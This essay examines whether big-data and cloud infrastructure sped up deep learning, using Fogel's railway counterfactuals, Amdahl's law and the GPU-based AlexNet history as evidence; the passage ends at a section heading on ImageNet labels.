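# Did big-data and cloud infrastructure speed up deep learning?

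## The claim and the computing it refers to

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A computer adjusts the networks' numerical settings using examples. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all rely on deep learning, which became prominent in the decade after 2011. In the first half of that decade, companies and open-source projects were also building tools for storing huge datasets, running programs on many machines at once and renting computers over the internet, usually called "big data" and "the cloud". Most of these tools served web search, advertising and online business, and few of their builders had neural networks in mind. Some people nonetheless argue that deep learning would have advanced more slowly without them.

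A clear statement of the claim appeared in a debate about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think and learn as broadly as a person, might arrive. Yarrow Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025) was posted that October on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that a new kind of AI could develop quickly, partly because so much tooling now exists. Another commenter, titotal, objected that the tooling fits today's methods. By the same logic, titotal wrote, someone in 2020 could have pointed to all the work behind Google searches and expected large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to arrive immediately.

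Byrnes responded to the comparison by saying that infrastructure of that sort did help. Between about 2010 and 2015, he wrote, people developed storage formats and software for distributed data, parallel computing and the cloud. He argued that once deep learning took off, researchers "would have made slower progress (on the margin)" without it. His examples were Docker and Kubernetes, two tools for packaging programs and running them on clusters of machines. About the size of the effect, he said only, "I do think it made more than zero difference."

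That claim is cautious, and earlier the same day Byrnes had said of machine-learning tooling in general that he was not a practitioner. It is also nearly impossible to refute, since it would be true if even one engineer had saved an afternoon. In the same thread, he made a bolder claim about computing power, the deep-learning software of the time and the supply of experts in parallel computing. He called these "bottlenecks in 2018" and presumed that without the bottlenecks, today's language models would have come years earlier. He gave no such estimate for the effect of big-data and cloud tools.

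### Who else credits the infrastructure

The most enthusiastic support comes from people who build such systems. In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) attribute the recent success of AI to a "perfect storm" of massive data, scalable computer systems and broad access to both. By their account, web companies began collecting large amounts of data at the end of the 1990s and built datacentres to hold it, some with nearly 100,000 servers. Google wrote software to process the data on cheap machines, open-source programmers produced their own version, and others added machine-learning libraries. Cloud companies then made the hardware available to everyone. By 2017 a researcher could test an algorithm on many specialised chips for a few thousand dollars, which the Berkeley group calls "unthinkable a decade ago".

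Deep learning enters this history late, though, and as a cause of new infrastructure rather than a result of it. Its successes, the group writes, "spurred a new wave of specialized software systems", among them TensorFlow and Caffe, two programs for building and training networks. The Berkeley group also had a stake in this account, though that does not make it wrong. Two of them, Ion Stoica and Ali Ghodsi, founded Databricks with Matei Zaharia, whose data-processing program Spark is at the centre of the company's business. Zaharia has since won the $250,000 ACM Prize in Computing, as The Next Web's *Databricks co-founder Matei Zaharia wins ACM Prize* (2026) reports. He was honoured for infrastructure that "has enabled large-scale machine learning, analytics, and AI at global scale", according to the citation on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Matei Zaharia* page.

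Jeff Dean of Google co-wrote MapReduce, the most influential big-data tool, so he had as much reason as anyone to praise such tools. Yet Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, gives the credit to specialised hardware and open-source frameworks, which are ready-made software for describing and training networks. He lists Torch (2003), Theano (2010), DistBelief and Caffe (early 2010s), TensorFlow (2015), PyTorch (2016) and JAX (2018). His section on hardware and software doesn't mention MapReduce, its open-source counterpart Hadoop, or rented computers. He does describe DistBelief, which trained one network across many machines, but Google built it for neural networks from the start. The essay is short and leaves much out, but the omission is still some evidence against the claim, because Dean knew both histories first-hand.

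Other writers list several causes. Miailhe and Hodes (2018), in *Understanding the rise of Artificial Intelligence*, see a convergence of big data, machine learning and "cloud super-computing". *Why are we living the age of AI applications right now?* (2025) lists five factors: industrial-scale cloud infrastructure, processors, the web, smartphones and research breakthroughs. Huerta (2020), in *Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and High Performance Computing on NSF-supported Cyberinfrastructure*, credits curated datasets, graphics chips, open-source frameworks and better network designs. Huerta treats big data mainly as a volume of data that older methods could not handle, which prompted new ones. Popular accounts often confuse big data in this sense with big-data *tools*. The abundance of photographs and text could have mattered enormously to deep learning even if the software that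 web companies used to process it mattered little. These lists also don't show how much each cause contributed.

### How a network learns, and why it likes graphics chips

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input might be the numbers that describe an image. The first layer multiplies them by its parameters (numbers set during training), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for a label such as "cat".

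Training sets the parameters by trial and correction. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, compares its answers with the right ones, and works out which way a small change to each parameter would shrink the error. The resulting list of corrections is the gradient. For example, a network with a single parameter *w* might predict *y* as *w* times *x*, and be trained on one example in which *x* is 2 and *y* is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network predicts 2, and the squared error is (2*w* − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16. The slope is negative, so *w* should increase. Increasing it by a tenth of the slope's size, or 1.6, brings *w* to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.2. A second step brings *w* to 2.92, close to the right value of 3. A real network adjusts millions or billions of parameters at once, over many thousands of steps.

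The arithmetic within a step is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and most of the products are independent of one another. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores that can run any kind of program. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to different numbers at once. Drawing video-game scenes requires this design, which also happens to suit neural networks. Dean cites a nearly twenty-fold speed-up on a GPU in 2004, and one of up to 72.6 times over the best CPU version for some learning algorithms in 2008.

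The steps must run in order because each correction to *w* depends on the value produced by the one before. Several machines can share a step by processing different examples, but in the simplest scheme they must pool their gradients before any of them starts the next step. They therefore have to exchange data constantly, and a slow network leaves them idle.

As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean wrote a thesis on parallel training, hoping that using 64 processors instead of one would let networks do interesting things. He now reckons that the computing available then was short by a factor of about a million, and he credits Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, with closing that gap from about 2008. Software that links a thousand machines perfectly supplies at most a factor of a thousand, so any contribution from the big-data tools came on top of a far larger change in hardware.

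### MapReduce, Hadoop and Spark

Before 2003, Google's engineers had written hundreds of special-purpose programs to process web pages and logs. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes most of these computations as simple, but they were hard to spread over hundreds or thousands of machines, some of which would fail during the run. The MapReduce library handles the distribution and the failures, so the programmer only has to write two short functions.

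Counting words is the standard example. Suppose one document contains "the cat sat" and another "the dog sat", and each sits on a different machine. The *map* function reads a document and puts out a pair for every word:

- first machine: (the, 1), (cat, 1), (sat, 1)
- second machine: (the, 1), (dog, 1), (sat, 1)

The library then groups all pairs that have the same word, and the *reduce* function adds up the numbers in each group, giving 2 for "the" and "sat" and 1 for "cat" and "dog". This is a needlessly roundabout way to count the words in two documents, but the same two functions still work on billions of documents because each machine can read its share independently of the others.

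That independence also makes failures easy to recover from. A master program splits the input into pieces, typically of 16 to 64 megabytes, assigns them to workers and regularly checks that each worker still responds. If one stops responding, the master gives its pieces to another. In August 2004 the average MapReduce job at Google ran on 157 machines, of which 1.2 failed before the job finished. In one test, engineers killed 200 of 1,746 worker processes in the middle of a large sort, and the job took only 5% longer.

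The paper contains one piece of evidence about time that is directly relevant to the larger question. When Google rewrote its search indexing system with MapReduce, one part of the code shrank from about 3,800 lines to 700, and a change that had taken a few months in the old system took a few days in the new one. This example compares MapReduce with a known substitute, Google's existing custom programs, and gives a rough measure of the time saved. However, it concerns web search, and comparisons this direct are hard to find for neural networks.

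Hadoop made the same design available to everyone else as free software. Spark, which Zaharia later created at Berkeley, keeps data in memory between passes, while MapReduce writes its results to disk each time. This makes Spark much better at jobs that go over the same data repeatedly.

Training a network is an extreme case of such a job, and MapReduce suits it badly. In one of Dean and Ghemawat's tests, a text search took 150 seconds, about a minute of which was start-up. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 steps with a new MapReduce job for each step would spend about 69 days on start-up alone. Engineers could work around this, for example by letting each machine train alone for a long stretch before averaging the results, and Google was using MapReduce for "large-scale machine learning problems" as early as 2004. But these tools fit deep learning better before training begins, in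 collecting, filtering and counting data, because the pieces of that work are independent.

### Rented machines and containers

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet and paying by use. Providers usually rent out virtual machines rather than whole physical ones. Software divides one physical computer into several virtual machines that behave as if they were separate, each with its own operating system, so that different customers can share the hardware safely.

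Renting servers changes which experiments a small group can afford. Berkeley Lab's *Above the Clouds* (2009) summarized a study of cloud economics by a dozen Berkeley faculty and graduate students. According to the summary, a thousand cloud servers for one hour cost no more than one in-house server for a thousand hours, an elasticity the study called "unprecedented in the history of IT". This cuts a six-week wait to an hour if the work splits into a thousand independent pieces. Trying a thousand different settings for a small network can be split this way, but training one large network can't, for the reason given above.

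A container is a lighter package than a virtual machine. It holds a program and the files it needs, and shares the operating system's core with other containers on the same machine. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (2016), an account by Google engineers of their own systems, distinguishes a container's isolation from its image. Isolation keeps programs on the same machine from interfering with each other. The image is the bundle of files, which lets the program run the same way on a laptop and in a datacentre. Deep-learning code tends to depend on exact versions of many libraries, so the image is the more useful part for a researcher who wants to rerun a colleague's experiment. Docker made images easy to build and share.

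Kubernetes manages thousands of containers. A user specifies what should be running, such as 50 copies of a program, and Kubernetes continuously compares that number with how many are running. If a machine fails and only 48 are left, it starts two more on other machines, so nobody has to restart them by hand.

Little of this was new inside Google. By 2016, its engineers had been managing containers at scale for more than ten years, mostly with an internal system called Borg, which remained the company's main system even after Kubernetes appeared. The underlying ideas are older and go back through the Solaris and FreeBSD operating systems to chroot, an early Unix command that gave a program its own view of the files. Kubernetes, which The Next Platform (2016) says launched in the summer of 2014, gave people outside Google a similar system for free.

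| Tool | Date | Use | Before 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapReduce | First version February 2003, paper 2004 | Processing data on many machines, inside Google | Yes |
| Hadoop | 2006 | Open-source counterpart of MapReduce | Yes |
| Google's internal containers | By about 2006 | Sharing machines between programs | Yes |
| Cloud rental | On sale by 2009 | Computers by the hour | Yes |
| Spark | Open-source release 2010 | Faster repeated passes over data | No |
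| Docker | 2013 | Building and sharing containers | No |
| Kubernetes | 2014 | Running containers on a cluster | No |

The dates complicate Byrnes's claim. Taken literally, it concerns what people developed between 2010 and 2015. Without those developments, researchers would still have had earlier forms of MapReduce, Hadoop and rented servers. They would have lost much more without the whole line of development since 2003, but that is a longer period than the one he named. His two examples, Docker and Kubernetes, are the youngest tools in the table. Dean dates the resurgence of neural networks from about 2008 and their remarkable progress from about 2011, so Docker and Kubernetes can't have helped to start either, and at most sped up what followed.

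### Used, necessary, or sooner

People who say that this infrastructure helped deep learning can mean three quite different things.

People who make this claim may mean that researchers used the tools. Papers, job advertisements and company blogs can show whether they did, and for some tools they clearly did. But use is weak evidence that the tools sped up deep learning, since the same researchers also used email and spreadsheets.

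They may mean that the tools were *necessary*, and that the results would not have come without them. The wording of much of the testimony suggests this. The Berkeley group writes that systems "have already proved essential", and the prize citation uses the word "enabled". Taken literally, this is the hardest version of the claim to defend, because one workable substitute would disprove it. General-purpose software almost always has a substitute, because programmers can write something cruder for the job at hand. Google indexed the web before it had MapReduce, though with more code and more trouble.

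Or they may mean that the tools brought results forward, so that the same network, with the same accuracy, appeared a month or a year earlier than it otherwise would have. This is what Byrnes means by slower progress on the margin, and it is the only one of the three claims that concerns the size of the effect. The natural way to measure it is by how much later the result would have come without the tool. Economic historians faced the same problem when they asked what railways had added to a country that already had canals.

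Lacking a tool usually delays a project by less than the labour the tool would save. A team might need four months to prepare its data while it waits nine months for its chips. If worse software doubled the preparation to eight months, the engineers would do four more months of work, but the result would arrive on the same day. If preparation took six months, doubling it to twelve would delay the result by three months, half of the extra labour. Savings like those MapReduce gave Google's indexing team would therefore speed up deep learning only where a project already had its chips and was waiting for its data or software.

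## How to judge what a technology added: the example of railways

The economist Robert Fogel, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work of this kind, argued that to find out what railways added to the American economy, one has to estimate how the country would have managed without them. In the middle of the twentieth century, most historians of the American economy thought it obvious that railways had made the country rich. Railways had taken most long-distance freight from boats, and cities such as Chicago and Atlanta had grown up around them. The economist W. W. Rostow called their influence "decisive". Fogel objected that all this showed only that the railways and the economy had grown together. The debate he started is the most thoroughly worked example of the question Byrnes's claim raises about computing tools.

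### Fogel's calculation

Fogel set out his method in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) and extended it in a book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). In both he took the year 1890 and asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by boat and wagon. He called the difference the *social saving*:

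social saving = (substitute's cost per unit − railway's cost per unit) × quantity carried

Leunig (2010) gives a simple example in *Social savings*, a survey of the method. If an innovation cuts a product's price from $10 to $8 and a million people buy it, the social saving is $2 million. Economic historians usually express this saving as a share of national income.

The estimate of what railways added depends almost entirely on the alternative they are compared with. In 1890, moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by train. Fogel estimated that with wagons as the only alternative, the loss on long-distance shipments of grain and meat alone would have exceeded a third of national income and set the economy back two decades. But all the major grain markets of the Midwest were on navigable water, and boats charged less than trains. Shipping wheat from Chicago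 to New York cost 0.52 cents per ton-mile by rail and 0.14 by water, so on freight charges alone, the railway seemed to have lost the country money.

Boat charges left out several real costs, however, and Fogel priced them one at a time:

| Extra cost of using water instead of rail, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo between vessels | 16 |
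| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and canals froze | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canals and river works paid for by taxes | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The $48 million for larger stocks is Fogel's estimate of what slow boats and frozen canals would cost. Earlier writers had treated these as fatal objections to water transport without estimating the cost. If boats take a month longer than trains and the canals close for five months, eastern cities can cope by holding half a year's extra supply. Fogel valued that stock at $297 million, which meant about $18 million a year in interest and $30 million in storage.

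The total of $70 million was about 0.6% of national income, which Fogel rounded up to "about 1 per cent". He estimated that losing 1% of national income would have set the economy back by about three months.

The 1964 book added the shorter trips between farms and the big markets, where wagons would have had to carry much more of the freight. Carting a crop from a remote farm could cost more than the crop was worth, so Fogel assumed that farmers would abandon the remotest land, and he counted the loss of that land instead of the cost of carting from it. This brought the figure for all farm products to 2.7% of national income, the estimate that later economists usually quote. He then used topographical maps to plan 37 new canals, 5,000 miles in all, that people could have dug if there had been no railways. With those canals, the figure fell to 1.8%. A cruder extension to all freight, with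 no allowance for abandoned farms, gave 4.7%.

Fogel also explained how a technology can take over a market while adding very little. Suppose a Chicago merchant makes nine cents on a 90-cent bushel of wheat, and the railway makes shipping two cents cheaper. The merchant's profit rises by 22%, which is reason enough to give up boats. Yet if every merchant did the same, the country would save only $3.3 million, or less than 0.03% of its income. Albert Fishlow, who made a rival estimate of the railways' value, also found that heavily used lines could add little. According to Leunig, Fishlow attributed only 8% of the total saving to the busy trunk lines, which mostly ran where good waterways already existed, and much more to the lines that replaced wagons.

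### What the social saving gets wrong

The formula multiplies the fall in cost by the quantity carried *after* the railway arrived. This overstates the gain, because people buy less when the price is higher. In the example above, suppose that only 800,000 people would have paid $10. Each of them gains the full $2, but the other 200,000 gain less because they would not have bought at $10. If a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1%, the true gain is about $1.79 million instead of $2 million.

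The error is small here because the price fell by only a fifth, but it grows quickly with larger falls. On the same assumption about demand, Leunig calculates that the true gain is 69% of the social saving when the price halves and 26% when it falls to a tenth. Fogel accepted the criticism in 1979 and estimated that it would reduce his agricultural figure by 28%. For computing tools the correction could be much bigger. Once MapReduce made it easy to process huge logs, Google's engineers surely ran many jobs that nobody would have bothered to write without it, and counting each of those as weeks of labour saved would be a mistake.

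Paul David, another economic historian, argued in 1969 that Fogel had instead underestimated the benefit of railways. A factory that can ship its goods across a continent can grow larger and may then make each item more cheaply, a gain that freight bills don't include. David suggested that such effects could make the total benefit ten times the social saving. Leunig considers this a very strong claim and points out that David named no industry in which it had happened, but offers mail-order retail as a plausible example. The Sears catalogue had 786 pages by 1897, and the business depended on quick, reliable delivery to customers everywhere, which canals could hardly have provided. Economists who have measured spillovers of this general sort have sometimes found little. Crafts and Mulatu found that cheaper transport had added only slightly to the benefits that British firms got from locating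 near one another in 1911.

David also doubted Fogel's imaginary canals. They cut the social saving by so much, for so little money, that they would have returned more than 50% a year to society, which suggests Fogel may have set their cost too low. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel answered that doubling the construction cost would raise his agricultural estimate only from 1.8% to 1.9%. That resolves the question of construction costs, but later research has contradicted his assumption that canals could have done the railways' work.

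Even researchers who agree on the method can reach different estimates. Fishlow's figure for 1890 was about twice Fogel's. Estimates for other countries range from 0.5% of national income in China in 1933 to more than 40% in Brazil in 1913. The values for Brazil and Mexico are high probably in part because those countries had few canals to use instead. Estimates also depend on the date. Nick von Tunzelmann put the social saving of Britain's steam engines in 1800 at only 0.2% of national income, but there were few engines then and they would improve for decades. An accurate early measurement of a technology can therefore be a poor guide to its eventual contribution.

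### The same railways, ten times the effect

By 1890 almost every American county had a railway or was near one, so a comparison of places with and without them is not much use. A new line also changes the prospects of towns hundreds of miles away. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by giving each county a score for its *market access*, roughly the number of people it could trade with, counting distant customers for less. In its simpler form:

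market access of a county = sum over other counties of (population × τ^−θ)

Here τ is 1 plus the cost of shipping as a share of the goods' value, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as shipping gets more expensive. If θ were 3, a city of a million people would count as about 750,000 when shipping added 10% to the cost of goods, and as about 300,000 when it added 50%.

To find the shipping costs, the two economists mapped every railway, waterway and wagon route and used a computer to find the cheapest path between each pair of counties. They measured how much farmland rose in value when a county's market access improved, and then deleted the railways from the map. Without the railways, farmland would have lost 60% of its value. Hornbeck (2025) reports in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* that this amounts to a yearly loss of 3.2% of national income, close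 to Fogel's 2.7% despite the quite different method.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, then used much the same map and estimated a loss of 26.7%, or about twelve years of productivity growth. Their estimate is larger because they dropped the assumption, made by Fogel and by Donaldson and Hornbeck, that businesses already produced the efficient amount. They did not find that railways had moved more goods or that farmland had gained much more from them, and they put the loss in land values at 3.5%.

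If they do, the last $100 a factory spends on labour and materials yields goods worth $100, and a slightly bigger factory adds nothing beyond its costs. But American manufacturers in the period spent on average only about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this as a sign that firms produced too little, perhaps because they had little competition or could not borrow. Suppose the last $100 of spending yields goods worth $120. A railway that leads factories to spend another $1 million now adds $200,000 of value, on top of any saving on freight. This gain comes from factories making more goods that were already worth more than they cost to produce, not from factories becoming more efficient.

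| Loss without railways in 1890 | Substitute | What else may change | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel, long-distance farm goods | Wagons only | Nothing | Over 33% |
| Fogel, long-distance farm goods | Boats and wagons | Nothing | 0.6% |
| Fogel's book, all farm goods | Boats and wagons | Farmers abandon remote land | 2.7% |
| Fogel's book, all farm goods | Boats, wagons and new canals | Farmers abandon remote land | 1.8% |
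| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Boats and wagons | People and farming move; loss measured in land values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Boats and wagons | Production moves; population stays the same | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Boats and wagons | Production moves; population is 66% lower | 26.7% |

The last two rows leave out the direct saving on freight. Adding Fogel's 2.7% to the 5.5% gives a total about three times his.

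The largest figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the population would have shrunk by two-thirds, because without railways most immigrants and their descendants would have lived somewhere else. If the country had lost only its immigrants and their American-born children, about a third of its people, the loss would have been 14%. The second is that there was a gap between what inputs cost and what they produced. With no gap outside manufacturing, the 26.7% falls to 16.5%, and with no gap anywhere it falls to zero. Even so, the argument undermines Fogel's belief that the social saving sets an upper limit. Hornbeck now says it is "not a meaningful upper bound". In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, the canals Fogel proposed would have made up for only 12% of the loss.

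Judging a research tool the same way means asking whether it only saved time for people already in the field or also drew in people and money that would have gone elsewhere. The time saved is easier to estimate, but for railways it was the smaller part of the gain. A larger field is a gain only if the newcomers achieved more there than they would have in their other work.

### Four questions for a research tool

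The railway debate suggests asking four things about any tool that may have sped up research:

1. Did the researchers use it? If not, it could have helped them only indirectly, for instance by lowering the price of something else they bought. If they did, that alone says little, as the wheat merchants show.
2. What would they have used instead? The answer has to include things they would have built for the purpose, as Fogel included canals that nobody had dug. The same railway was worth over a third of national income against wagons and under 1% against boats.
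3. How much later would the result have come? Fogel's three months and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's twelve years are answers in this form, though for different parts of the economy.
4. Was the tool's part of the work the bottleneck? A large saving on a small part of a project barely moves the finishing date.

The last point has a formula. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without the tool. A share *s* of that time goes on work the tool can speed up, such as preparing data, and the remaining 1 − *s* goes on everything else. If the tool makes its part *k* times faster, that part now takes *s*/*k*, and the whole project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*. Speed is the old time divided by the new time:

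overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. If data preparation takes 10% of a twelve-month project and a tool makes it ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.10 and finishes about five weeks sooner. A tool that made the preparation instantaneous would save only a few more days. The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the project's original time spent on the step that the tool improves.

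The formula assumes that the tasks are done one after another, so *s* should exclude data preparation that a team could finish while waiting for its chips.

Fogel's problem with quantities also arises in another form, because researchers can usually report only how they spend their time *with* the tool. Suppose running jobs on a cluster takes 5 days of a 100-day project, and the same jobs would take ten times as long without the tool. The project would then take 145 days. But hardly anyone would accept that delay. They would run fewer jobs and choose them more carefully, just as farmers without railways would not have gone on carting wheat for hundreds of miles, so the project would lose less than 45 days. How much less depends on how useful the extra jobs were.

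### Backup causes, and causes that need each other

The obvious test of whether one thing caused another is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. Philosophers who study causation have long worried about cases in which this test fails. David Lewis, who had built a theory on the idea behind the test, discusses a well-known counterexample in *Causation as Influence* (2000). Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to break, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

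Software tools often have backups, as Suzy's throw had Billy's. A team may run its experiments in Docker, and Docker may be what made them run, even though two or three other ways of packaging a program would have worked. Docker then deserves some of the credit for the result, but not all of it. Lewis's revised theory covers when and how an effect happens as well as whether it does. The same idea applies when we measure how much later a result would have come without a tool. Suzy's throw broke the bottle a fraction of a second sooner than Billy's would have, and a tool with a good backup may bring a result forward by a week.

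When several causes are all necessary, adding up the difference each one made leads to the opposite mistake, overcounting. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing together on a platform that raises a lift. No one else is available, and if any of the four stays away, all the miners die. Each rescuer therefore makes a difference of a hundred lives, and the four differences add up to four hundred, though there are only a hundred miners.

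*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates the same arithmetic with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can damage the brain. The damage requires both the faulty gene and an ordinary diet, and doctors can prevent it by changing the diet. All of the damage is therefore attributable to genes, and all of it is also attributable to food. Likewise, if a neural network needed both a graphics chip and a million labelled pictures, 100% of the result is attributable to each. Lists that divide the credit for deep learning among data, chips and software cannot properly account for this overlap.

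Parfit also imagines a fifth person who would take the place of any rescuer who stayed away. Now no single rescuer changes the number of lives saved, yet together they save a hundred. Adding up the separate effects of several causes therefore gives too large a total when the causes need one another and too small a total when they can replace one another. Big-data and cloud tools do some of both. Researchers who lost either Spark or Hadoop could use the other, but if they lost both, they would have to write their own programs. An estimate for the whole group therefore needs its own counterfactual, rather than a sum of the estimates for each tool.

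### How soon a substitute appears

A backup can also be something that someone else is about to invent, and history suggests that this is common. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that once the necessary knowledge and demand exist, it matters less who is working on the invention.

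The gap between the first inventor and the next is a useful measure of delay. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. About a fifth fell within a single year, but about a third were spread over ten years or more, so a technology with several independent inventors could still have arrived years later without the first one.

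Such lists are also a biased sample, because they include only discoveries made more than once. This makes duplication look more certain than it is. But researchers usually stop when they hear that a rival has succeeded, so the lists miss many near-duplicates. Deciding whether two inventions are the same takes judgement too, and a rough equivalent might not have done the same job.

Without a given piece of general-purpose software, a substitute would probably have appeared quickly, because many companies had the same problems with large datasets and unreliable machines and could pay programmers to solve them. Hadoop is poor evidence of this, since its programmers worked from Google's published description of MapReduce instead of inventing the design independently. Containers are better evidence, because without Docker in 2013, programmers could have started from one of the older container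 systems.

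## AlexNet in 2012: gaming chips and labels from Amazon's online workers

AlexNet is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, an annual competition in recognising what photographs show. Its victory made neural networks popular again among computer-vision researchers, and histories of deep learning usually treat it as a turning point. AlexNet needed a great deal of cheap computing power, which came from chips built for video games, and more than a million correctly labelled photographs, whose labels came through a web service run by Amazon. Both had been scarce a decade earlier. The labels support Byrnes's claim better than the chips do.

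### Two graphics cards for six days

Contestants in 2012 trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, 120 of them breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses for each new photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built at the University of Toronto, and 26.2% for the runner-up. Older methods had cut the best error rate on the 2010 contest's test photographs only from 28.2% to 25.7% in two years, and AlexNet cut it to 17.0%.

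AlexNet has 60 million parameters in eight layers. Five layers are convolutional, which means each applies the same small grids of parameters at every position in the image. A grid that detects a vertical edge in one corner will therefore detect it anywhere, and the layer needs far fewer parameters than if it learned each position separately.

Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a consumer model. The network did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so the Toronto researchers put half of it on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The cards could read each other's memory directly, which avoided the delays of sending data between machines. The second card was not essential. It cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card network that had about as many parameters but half as many filters in most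 of its convolutional layers, while AlexNet's lead on the 2010 photographs was almost nine points.

None of this needed a cluster, a rented computer or Hadoop. Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, 1.2 million of them take up about 240 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. To get more training examples, the researchers also used shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. A Python program made these on the computer's main processor while the graphics cards processed the previous batch, so faster data software would not have shortened the training. The researchers expected their results to improve with "faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

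Clusters were an option, since Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network on 1,000 of Google's machines in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. Researchers had also used a cluster on ImageNet, but for the methods that AlexNet went on to beat. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project that collected and labelled ImageNet's photographs, describes tests of older methods in her 2010 slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*. The tests covered about 9 million images in 10,000 categories, and the methods train a separate classifier for every category. One method needed six years of processor time, so her team spread the work over a cluster, but a single run of experiments still took weeks.

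The 10,000 classifiers do not depend on one another, so the job can be split across machines almost as easily as counting words. At best, however, they classified only 6.4% of images correctly. On nearly the same images, a slightly deeper version of AlexNet later got 32.6% right with its first guess. If cheap clusters influenced image recognition at all before 2012, they probably helped AlexNet's rivals.

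### Chips that gamers had paid for

Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card for other work had to rewrite the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this for neural networks and got modest gains in speed. That year Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, a language much like C for general calculations on its cards. CUDA was very important software infrastructure, but it came from a chip maker and was developed independently of big-data tools and the cloud.

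Researchers quickly began training deep networks on graphics cards. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Training was up to 70 times faster on a GTX 280 card than on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 45 million parameters on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day.

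Programmers already divided examples among ordinary processor cores for simpler kinds of machine learning, and Raina and colleagues cited MapReduce as an example. They explained that they had not done the same because their method's updates have to run in order. Processors that compute many updates separately and add them up at the end are no longer running the same method. A graphics card instead splits the arithmetic *within* each update. In December 2009, Scherer and Behnke adapted convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, for Nvidia's cards in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*.

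In Lugano, Switzerland, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) then used one of these cards, a GTX 280 in a single desktop computer, to train a plain network on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* reports an error rate of 0.35%, the lowest published until then. The best network took 114.5 hours to train. The card did the main calculations 40 times faster than the processor, so the same run without it would have taken about six months. They thought a cluster would be hard to use because of communication delays between computers. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

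*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports that the group lowered the error to 0.31% the next year by combining several networks. The group then moved on to harder tasks. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports an error rate of 0.54% on German traffic signs, about half that of people, after 37 hours of training on four graphics cards. The group also trained a network on about 939,000 handwritten Chinese characters, and its error rate was 6.5%, against 10.0% for the best earlier method. This training took a few days with graphics cards, and the group estimated that it would have taken more than a year without them.

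Cireşan and colleagues published these results in February 2012, seven months before AlexNet won. So several groups were already using gaming chips to train neural networks, and people who wanted better-looking games had paid for the chips' development. Without the cloud and big-data tools, these training runs would almost certainly have happened on the same dates.

### How ImageNet got its labels

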